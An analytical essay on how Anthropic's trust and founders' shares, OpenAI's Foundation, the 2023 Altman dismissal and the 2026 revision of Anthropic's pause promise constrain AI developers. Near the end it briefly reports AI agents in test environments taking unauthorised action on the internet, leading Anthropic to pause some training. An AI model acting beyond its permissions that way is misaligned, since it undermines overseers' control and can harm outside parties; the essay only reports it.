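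A company can also give up the status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the votes approve, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Anthropic's founders hold just over half the general vote, so under the ordinary rule they could approve such an amendment alone. But the board would have to propose it first, and the founders do not choose most of the board.

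### Four seats out of seven

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it wanted directors with the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust therefore holds a special share, Class T, which carries no claim on profits but elects four of the seven directors. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. According to Zinner, trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote after giving notice to a board committee. Investors therefore cannot appoint their own trustees.

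Two accounts of the trustees' power seem to conflict, but both can be right because the trustees act through directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

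If the trustees think a planned release is dangerous, they can advise the board against it. If the board disagrees, the trustees can remove directors they elected and choose new ones. Four new directors who agreed could outvote the other three and order the chief executive to wait, or dismiss him. But the trustees would have to be willing to remove people like Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, over one product decision, and to do it before the launch. They will usually have more influence by picking cautious directors in the first place and talking to them. They reportedly had a part in one limited model release.

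Four out of seven is also the smallest possible majority, so the trust loses any vote in which one of its directors sides with the other three. The trust also does not fully control all four seats. 凤凰网科技 explains that one of the four is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates this director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. In an open conflict, the trust could be sure of three seats, the founders could elect three, and the employees might decide who held the seventh.

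Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its first public filing for the listing, provides for employees other than the co-founders to receive Class E shares. These shares have no financial value and carry votes only on certain limited matters. Whom Anthropic hires could therefore affect how much power the trust has. Employees who joined for the mission might back the trustees in a dispute about safety, while those worried about the share price might not.

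The trust has not always used its power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned on May 22. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, counted three remaining directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The seat was still empty in late October. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied vote. The trustees could have elected a replacement, but for five months they left the trust without the majority it was entitled to and Amodei with the deciding vote.

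Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kingston, who wrote before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees represented foreign policy and economic disruption better than the risk of losing control of AI. He also noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI, so a trustee can be worried without being a specialist. But trustees who need the company's staff to explain a test result will find it hard to argue that the staff have misread it.

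### The founders' share

The listing added a second special share, Class F, which belongs to a company owned by seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said the purpose was to insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

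Extra votes for founders are common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's version is unusually strong because issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote. The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings and would keep the same share of the vote after doing so.

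Outside investors therefore have little say. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Holders of ordinary Class A shares, including those the public can buy, have the remaining 49.9% of the vote, so even a fund that bought all of these shares could not elect a director while the founders voted together.

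Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the share. Seven people voting cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, but if one founder left, the other six could split evenly. The share's votes would then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Such a split could therefore give the public shareholders control of three board seats.

The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained members for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust would still choose most of the board, but ordinary shareholders would gain control of the general vote and the other three seats, so the trust would have to deal with investors without the founders as intermediaries.

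Class F lets Anthropic's founders ignore investors whether the founders' judgment is good or bad, so it makes the company more careful only when the founders are more cautious than the investors. If a large fund wanted to cut a month of safety testing, the founders could keep the testing. But if the founders wanted to cut that month because a rival was ahead, they could do so even if several pension funds objected for fear of a disaster that would hurt everything else the funds own.

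Before the listing, loops reports, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, while investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. The founders' share now decides all three seats, and the trust still controls four. The founders therefore gained power at investors' expense, and the trust became the only body outside the founders' control with a formal role in choosing directors. The case for relying on Anthropic's structure to restrain its founders now depends heavily on whether anyone can overrule the trust.

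### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It said the required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors, but it did not publish the figures. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that outsiders therefore could not tell how much power the trustees had. If a few big investors could abolish the trust, the trustees would keep their power only while those investors tolerated their decisions.

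The charter in force in early October 2026 contained no such override. loops found that converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. In 2023 the override reassured investors that trustees could not wreck the company. If he is right, insiders now hold that power, including some the trust is supposed to oversee.

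How much this weakens the trust depends on the wording of the trust agreement and the final charter, especially on whether outside investors still vote separately. Suppose changing the trust takes 75% of the general vote. Investors could not reach that without the founders, who hold 50.1%. The founders would need another 24.9%, about half of the Class A votes, some of which employees hold. If the rules also require a separate majority of outside investors, the trust is safer, because both the founders and the investors would have to vote to change it. If the votes of founders and employees are enough, the trust would survive a serious dispute only if enough employees sided with it against their own bosses.

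### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has more power on paper. It appoints the company's whole board and can remove any director, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release directly.

Those powers come with conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated before they allowed the restructuring of October 2025. These officials oversee charities in their states, and OpenAI was moving a charity's assets into a company with investors. Under the conditions, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, so they may not consider what a delay would cost shareholders. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes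 to its governance.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety decisions than Anthropic's do. An Anthropic director who votes to release a model whose safety is in doubt can say that she balanced safety against revenue, but an OpenAI director is not allowed to consider revenue. He can still argue that the mission itself favours a release, for example because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. He can also argue that the decision isn't about safety. If a model gives bad medical advice slightly more often than the last one, the directors have to decide whether that is a safety problem or a matter of product quality, and the stricter duty applies only if they decide it is a safety problem.

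The Foundation's independence is weaker than its powers. When the restructuring took effect, every member of its board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the corporation's board. People who approved a release in one role would have been supervising themselves in the other. The attorneys general required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the corporation's board, and they secured Kolter the right to observe that board's meetings. If only two directors are separate, they can raise concerns, but the other directors can still outvote them.

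Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has a large financial stake to protect. A funding round that closed in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which would make a 26% holding worth about $220 billion. If a delay lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $11 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good causes. Its directors would not receive that money themselves, but they could sincerely believe that a quick release would do more good.

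| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the board | The trust elects four directors and the founders' share three | The Foundation elects all directors |
| Who can stop a release | The board and chief executive | The board, the chief executive and the Foundation's safety committee |
| What directors must weigh on safety | Shareholders, people affected and the mission | The mission only |
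| The guardian's financial stake | None | Shares in the company, 26% in October 2025 |
| Main outside enforcer | Shareholders with enough stock to sue | Two state attorneys general |

Attorneys general can take a charity to court when it strays from its purpose, which gives OpenAI an outside enforcer that Anthropic lacks. Private critics have had less success. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its change of direction, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026. Attorneys general have many other duties, though, and would first have to find out that the directors had broken the terms. Kolter's testimony that his committee twice asked for delays is better evidence that the structure works, because it shows people inside the organisation using their powers.

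### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had even more legal control in 2023. It controlled the whole organisation, its members chose their own successors, and no shareholder could vote them out. The six members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who were from outside the company.

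On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as board chair. In a statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

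Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse Altman's dismissal. On Sunday night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed it.

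Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back after an "unprecedented employee revolt" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). D'Angelo stayed on as a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make 770 people work for his replacement. Nadella's offer made it easy for employees to leave, because they could keep working with their colleagues at Microsoft, which had the computers and already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Many employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The crisis put that sale at risk, which gave them a financial reason to sign the letter whether or not they admired Altman.

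Holding firm might not have served the mission either, because if the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have built much the same models at a company with no nonprofit above it. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That would have been true if the work had stopped, but Nadella had arranged for it to continue at Microsoft.

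Some of the failure was avoidable. The directors did not publish their reasons, prepare Microsoft or have a permanent successor ready. Employees might have been less eager to follow Altman if they had seen evidence that he misled the board. It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. A law firm's review for the new board found that the directors dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, among other things. The episode is therefore good evidence that staff and investors can defeat a guardian who dismisses a popular leader without explanation, but weaker evidence that they could defeat one who blocks a single release and publishes an alarming test result.

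Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty if directors it had elected dismissed Dario Amodei. Six other founders might leave with him, and several companies would pay whatever it took to hire them. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than OpenAI's did, but many of them joined because they trusted these founders. The trustees are likely to have the most influence in a dispute that divides the founders or the staff.

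### Guardians nobody can remove

The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Reiter argued in May 2026 that guardians can have too much protection. According to Fortune (2026), they call this danger the "Ben & Jerry's risk", meaning that guardians may harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. Their argument complicates the natural conclusion after 2023 that guardians need more protection.

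Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that would choose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, because sales there were inconsistent with its values. Several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever, and its investors suffered. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local manufacturer, which went on selling in the settlements. The independent board sued and later settled, but it had lost its influence over sales there.

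Suppose a trust blocks an AI company's model for a year over a risk that turns out to be small. Customers move to a less careful rival, which uses their money to train a more dangerous model. This harms both the investors and the people the trust meant to protect. If nobody can remove the trustees, they can make the same mistake the following year. Investors who foresee this will demand better terms, so the careful company will have less to spend than its rivals. Fried and Reiter therefore defend a power to remove such guardians. Fried also thinks that OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation did not solve the underlying problem.

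The Ben & Jerry's case supports them only in part. The independent directors were secure in their seats, but they did not control the business, and Unilever could sell it without their consent. One could at least as easily conclude that they failed because they had too little power. OpenAI's board was in a similar position in 2023. It had complete control of the organisation but could not control where its staff went.

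Stein-Perlman's worry about a powerless trust applies to any removal power. Nobody can write a rule that removes overseers when they are wrong but protects them when they are right and cost the company money, because the two cases look alike at the time. A trustee who blocks a profitable release will seem mistaken to the people losing money, and if they can remove her, she may never block one. Nobody would then need to use the power, and an outsider might take its disuse as a sign that the trust was independent.

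The speed of removal matters because shareholders who can replace a trustee overnight can reverse her decision before it has any effect. If removal takes six months, she can still impose a three-month delay, and shareholders can still get rid of someone who keeps making bad decisions. It also matters who holds the power to remove trustees. Fried and Reiter want to protect investors from bad guardians, but giving this power to founders and employees would not do that, since investors could not use it. It would not answer the worry that trustees would be powerless either, because the founders could use it against a trust that was restraining them, with employees as the main safeguard.

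### How a company can drift without anyone choosing it

A company may drift from its mission even if nobody can remove the mission's guardians. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way this happens, which they called amoral drift, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it behaves carefully and $110 if it does not. A bidder who plans to be careless offers $105. One shareholder owns 1,000 of the company's billion shares and would give up $20,000 to keep it careful. Selling earns her an extra $5,000. She would refuse if the outcome depended on her alone, but her shares almost certainly won't decide it, so she sells. Thousands of others reason the same way, and the bidder gets the company even though most of its owners wanted it to stay careful.

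Anthropic's founders' share prevents a bidder from buying control of the company from the public. At OpenAI, the Foundation's right to appoint the whole board has the same effect. Both companies are therefore much better protected against a takeover bid than an ordinary listed company.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift describes how AI companies can drift towards profit without a takeover. They depend on people with rare skills and on investors with enormous amounts of money and computing power. Either group can push a company towards profit by threatening to withhold what it supplies, as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft did in 2023 without casting a vote.

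Anthropic has also made itself dependent on outsiders. It has agreed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Five of the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the listing already sell it chips or computing capacity. Those shares carry no general vote, but Zinner explains that suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent. He adds that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

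A trustee who wanted to delay a major model would have to consider those bills, whatever her legal powers. The listing has eased that pressure somewhat, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. That would cover about twenty months of commitments at the coming year's rate, before counting what customers pay.

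## What does a company lose by breaking a public safety promise?

Courts usually can't enforce a company's public safety promises, unlike the powers that trustees and directors use to restrain it. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023, as voluntary. In February 2026 it withdrew the policy's best-known promise, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. If such promises restrain a company, they do so because breaking them would damage its reputation.

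### How a promise can bind without a court

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) why a seller might keep a promise that no court will enforce. Buyers who trust the seller pay somewhat more than the product costs to make. A seller who secretly lowers the quality saves money once, but the buyers find out, and the seller loses that extra profit on every later sale. The seller therefore makes more money by keeping the promise, as long as the future profit is worth more than the one-time saving.

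An AI developer that has promised to finish certain safeguards before a release faces a similar choice. Let G be the profit it would gain once by breaking the promise, π the extra profit it earns each year because people trust it, and r the annual rate at which it discounts future profit. Extra profit of π a year, starting next year and continuing indefinitely, is worth π/r today. The developer keeps its promise if

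G < π / r

This assumes that a breach always comes to light. If the people who could punish the developer notice with probability p, and it loses nothing when they don't, the condition becomes

G < p × π / r

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until its safeguards are ready, but would gain $3 billion by releasing it early. Trust earns the developer $600 million a year, which is worth $6 billion if the developer discounts future profit at 10%. If everyone would notice the breach, the developer would lose more than it gained, so it would keep its promise. If the chance of discovery were only 40%, the expected loss would fall to $2.4 billion and the developer would break the promise.

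Commercial pressure can make breaking the promise more profitable than keeping it in two ways. A rival's launch might raise the gain from an early release to $7 billion, which is more than the trust is worth even if discovery is certain. Competition can also make future profit less certain. If the developer's leaders see a 20% chance each year of losing their market whatever they do, they will discount future profit at roughly 30%. The trust is then worth only $2 billion to them, so they would break the promise for the original gain of $3 billion.

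Klein and Leffler also saw that the mechanism fails when a seller knows which sale will be its last, because no later profit is at risk. Some people in AI expect the first company whose models can improve themselves to gain a lead that nobody can close. An executive who believed this would have little reason to protect the company's reputation as it neared such a lead, when a safety promise would matter most.

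### Specific, observable, and important to someone

A company loses almost nothing by breaking a promise to "take safety seriously", because people would disagree about what counts as breaking it. A binding promise has to be specific enough for others to recognise a breach. They must also be able to see the relevant facts, and at least some of them must care about the breach and have something the company wants.

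This last condition is harder to meet for safety than for the products Klein and Leffler had in mind. Buyers of those products punish a seller because the bad product hurt them. But if a developer weakens the safeguards that stop its model from helping someone build a biological weapon, most of the potential victims aren't customers and can't punish it by canceling a subscription. Someone else has to act for them, such as an engineer who resigns or a legislator who writes a stricter law.

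OpenAI made an unusually specific promise in July 2023, when it said it would give its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Only insiders could check whether OpenAI kept the promise, because outsiders could not see how much computing power it had or who was using it. OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements made it even less likely that outsiders would learn of a broken promise. In May 2024, as the team broke up, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

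### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Anthropic may never have made its most disputed promise, which was not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed the company had this policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern got the same impression when he talked to Dario Amodei in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for safety research but release only second-best ones, to avoid pushing its rivals to go faster.

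Anthropic's early conduct fitted this account. The company wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Then in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said was better than its rivals' models on most common tests. Some employees later said that holding back had been a temporary strategy and never an explicit commitment.

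Without a published text, nobody can show whether Amodei changed his mind, expressed himself badly or let people believe what they wanted to. Even if he made a promise, it could hardly have bound the company, because each listener had a different version and nobody had defined the frontier. A vague assurance is much harder to break than a precise one but can win almost as much trust, so investors and recruits may still have given Anthropic money or years of work because of what they thought they heard.

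### What a safety brand does to the penalty

Klein and Leffler thought of a brand as something like a hostage, because a company spends heavily to build it and it becomes worthless if the company cheats. On this view, a safety brand makes safety promises more credible. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that before Amodei rang the Nasdaq's opening bell in November 2026, he said an "obsession with safety" had been in Anthropic's DNA from the start. His statement added to the brand that Anthropic would lose by breaking its safety promises.

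People also punish hypocrisy separately from the harm it does. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people resent hypocrites for falsely signalling their own virtue. People were much more lenient towards hypocrites who admitted to the behaviour they condemned. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner and colleagues found that consumers thought a company more hypocritical if it announced its high standards before they learned of its bad conduct than if it announced them afterwards.

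The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people have signed. The statement accepts that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as the safe company.

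The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for arguing that AI should advance faster. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed. People who would never agree on what a safe company ought to do can still agree that a company is hypocritical. That makes the protest larger, but it also makes the protesters hard to satisfy, since a concession that pleased Soares might well annoy Verdon.

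A good reputation can also make people more forgiving. Paul Godfrey and colleagues (2009) studied how share prices reacted to 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions, and found that companies with a record of helping society at large lost less value. When outsiders can't tell whether a company was unlucky or dishonest, a good record leads them to assume it was unlucky. If Anthropic loosens a safeguard, people who share its worries may suppose that it thought hard about the decision. They would probably not assume the same of xAI. These sympathisers are also the people most likely to read a safety framework closely, so the people best placed to notice a broken promise could penalise the company less for it.

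### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for models that could do more harm. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 version as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. The wording changed most between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May of that year, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24.

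| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would stop | If a model in training is as capable as one that needs stronger security: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | If Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" while that lead lasts. It will also delay if all such rivals have strong safety measures and it has not matched them |
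| If rivals go ahead without safeguards | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", while admitting the risk and pressing the US government to act | No commitment to delay. Of its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements for each capability threshold | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
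| Who approves going ahead | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the trust | The same two people, but the board and the trust must also approve if rivals' risks are a major part of the argument |

The old sentence about ASL-3 required nothing more of Anthropic, which had put those safeguards in place in May 2025, but the general rule behind it was about to become expensive to follow. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have needed security strong enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out a lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the company withdrew the promise just as G, the gain from breaking it, was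 about to rise.

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons the same day. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models did so well on quick tests that the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available before it ended. Anthropic had hoped clear warning signs would persuade governments to act, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher requirements also looked impossible for one company to meet. The research institute RAND considers its own top security standard "currently not possible".

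Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the next level so that it was easy to reach. The company said it rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Anthropic deserves credit for that, since few outsiders would have noticed the trick.

These reasons better explain why the requirements needed rewriting than why Anthropic had to drop the promise to pause. A promise to stop if the safeguards aren't ready is meant for cases where a requirement proves too hard, even though keeping it then takes a greater sacrifice. Anthropic's more relevant argument is that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told Business Insider the change reflected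 "heightened competition".

The argument from rivals is serious, but it would have been just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and was already competing with OpenAI and Google. The argument also depends on Anthropic being right that its rivals are less careful, and every developer is inclined to believe that about its rivals.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He writes that some of them have concluded that all AI companies' safety commitments are worthless, and he asks why any other company should commit itself if Anthropic can't. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares is unsure whether it is right to build dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change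 the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By his standard, the loss of the pause matters less than how hard Anthropic works for rules that would stop everyone at once.

### A promise that applies when it is cheapest

The remaining pause commitment in Anthropic's policy applies mainly when the company is well ahead or its rivals are already being careful, and in both cases a delay would set it back relatively little. The policy does not promise a pause when a less careful rival is close behind, which is when the company would gain most from rushing. A company that expected to break its word under pressure would be wise to limit its promise in this way.

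The remaining promise is also hard for outsiders to check. They would need to know whether Anthropic had "clear evidence" that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, and whether Anthropic's own model counted as highly capable. The company changed that definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define. The difficulty is real, but few outsiders could now say with confidence that the company had crossed the threshold and carried on.

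After readers asked about the February text, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. It now says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover. Any company is free to do that, so the sentence does not commit Anthropic to anything.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic still paused some training in September, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. So a company can be cautious without a promise, but outsiders could not have counted on that caution in advance.

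### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes an exception that allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

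OpenAI's exception is stricter than the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which did not require Anthropic to stay more careful than the rival. If OpenAI ever used its exception, outsiders could also check which rival model had triggered it and how the two companies' safeguards compared. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using its exception, to prepare for a situation that, in its own words, "has not yet arisen". A company that uses an exception it published beforehand comes closer to keeping its promise than one that removes the rule.

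OpenAI's minimum could still turn out to be very low. Suppose three developers each have ten layers of protection and promise to stay one layer ahead of the least careful. If one drops to two layers, the others may drop to three without breaking their promises. The least careful company then sets the standard for everyone, which Anthropic says it fears. OpenAI can also rewrite its framework. In the same revision, it stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it tracks, and that change provoked no response like *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

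### What the revision cost Anthropic

Anthropic announced the revision itself, so the chance of discovery was 100%. Any penalty should therefore have been visible in the months that followed.

The evidence on staff is mixed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before December. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over AI safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. But the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, and the researchers' complaints were largely about the same thing. The February revision may have added to their distrust without being the main cause. Zeki's August figures still showed Anthropic hiring far more researchers than it lost, though nobody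 can count the people who decided not to apply.

Any loss of customers was too small to show in the third-quarter accounts. Few customers had reason to care about a clause on training pauses, and no leading rival offered a firmer promise to those who did. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers punish a dishonest seller by switching to an honest one, but this fails if every seller has reserved the right to change its promises.

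Investors seem not to have minded. A funding round earlier in February valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and the listing in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. Revenue growth could easily have hidden a loss of a few billion dollars in value, but not a loss large enough to frighten a board. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened on November 30, after Amodei announced the training delay. Investors evidently did not punish that much caution, though the delay was short and rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend.

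The effect on policymakers is the hardest to trace, because the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military uses of Claude in the same week as the revision, and that dispute soon dominated the company's relations with Washington. Earlier versions of the policy had brought Anthropic influence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's opponents can now cite the revision when the company asks lawmakers to trust its judgement.

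Anthropic's visible loss was mostly the goodwill of people who worry about AI risk. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company losing allies who had helped to make it. This could hurt Anthropic more later than it has so far, because it recruits from that community and relies on it for a sympathetic hearing when something goes wrong. But if leaders elsewhere were watching to see what happens when a company withdraws a safety promise, they saw that it can still quadruple in value within nine months.

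### Promises without punishment in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that obliged members to follow codes on safety and pollution. In the programme's early years, the association did not require outside inspections or expel members who fell short.

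Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's public register of toxic releases to compare each chemical plant's emissions from 1987 to 1996 with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Companies with relatively dirty plants were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members and estimated that joining raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

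Members may have polluted more because they shared a reputation. A company could display the programme's badge while leaving others to do the work that gave the badge its value. Companies could do this easily because nobody punished them for it, even though the emissions figures were public. Few of a chemical company's customers lived near its plants, and the association had little wish to embarrass its members.

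The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. OpenAI and Anthropic publish separate promises under their own names, so each suffers most of the damage when it breaks one, which should make their promises stronger than a shared code. But their promises are also harder to check than the ones that failed in the chemical industry. Chemical companies had to report their emissions in pounds to a government register, while no public register records how thoroughly an AI company tested a model or how well it guards against theft.

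### Does an open revision break a promise?

Anthropic's defenders reply that it broke no promise. An insider's personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The 2025 policy did provide for changes, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose and the board would approve after consulting the trust.

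Revising a rule in public is morally different from ignoring it in secret. An employee who disagrees with a published change can resign before the next model arrives, and a legislator can propose a law. *The MisAnthropic Statement* is unfair to the February revision when it says that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. Anthropic published a long explanation of that revision, and the change made headlines around the world.

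But a promise to pause matters because of what it makes the company do when pausing would hurt it. If the company can drop the promise at that point without losing anything, outsiders learned only what it intended to do in 2023. A promise that the company can revise is binding only if the company loses something by revising it. Anthropic did lose some goodwill when it revised its promise, so the promise had some force, though less than many people had assumed.

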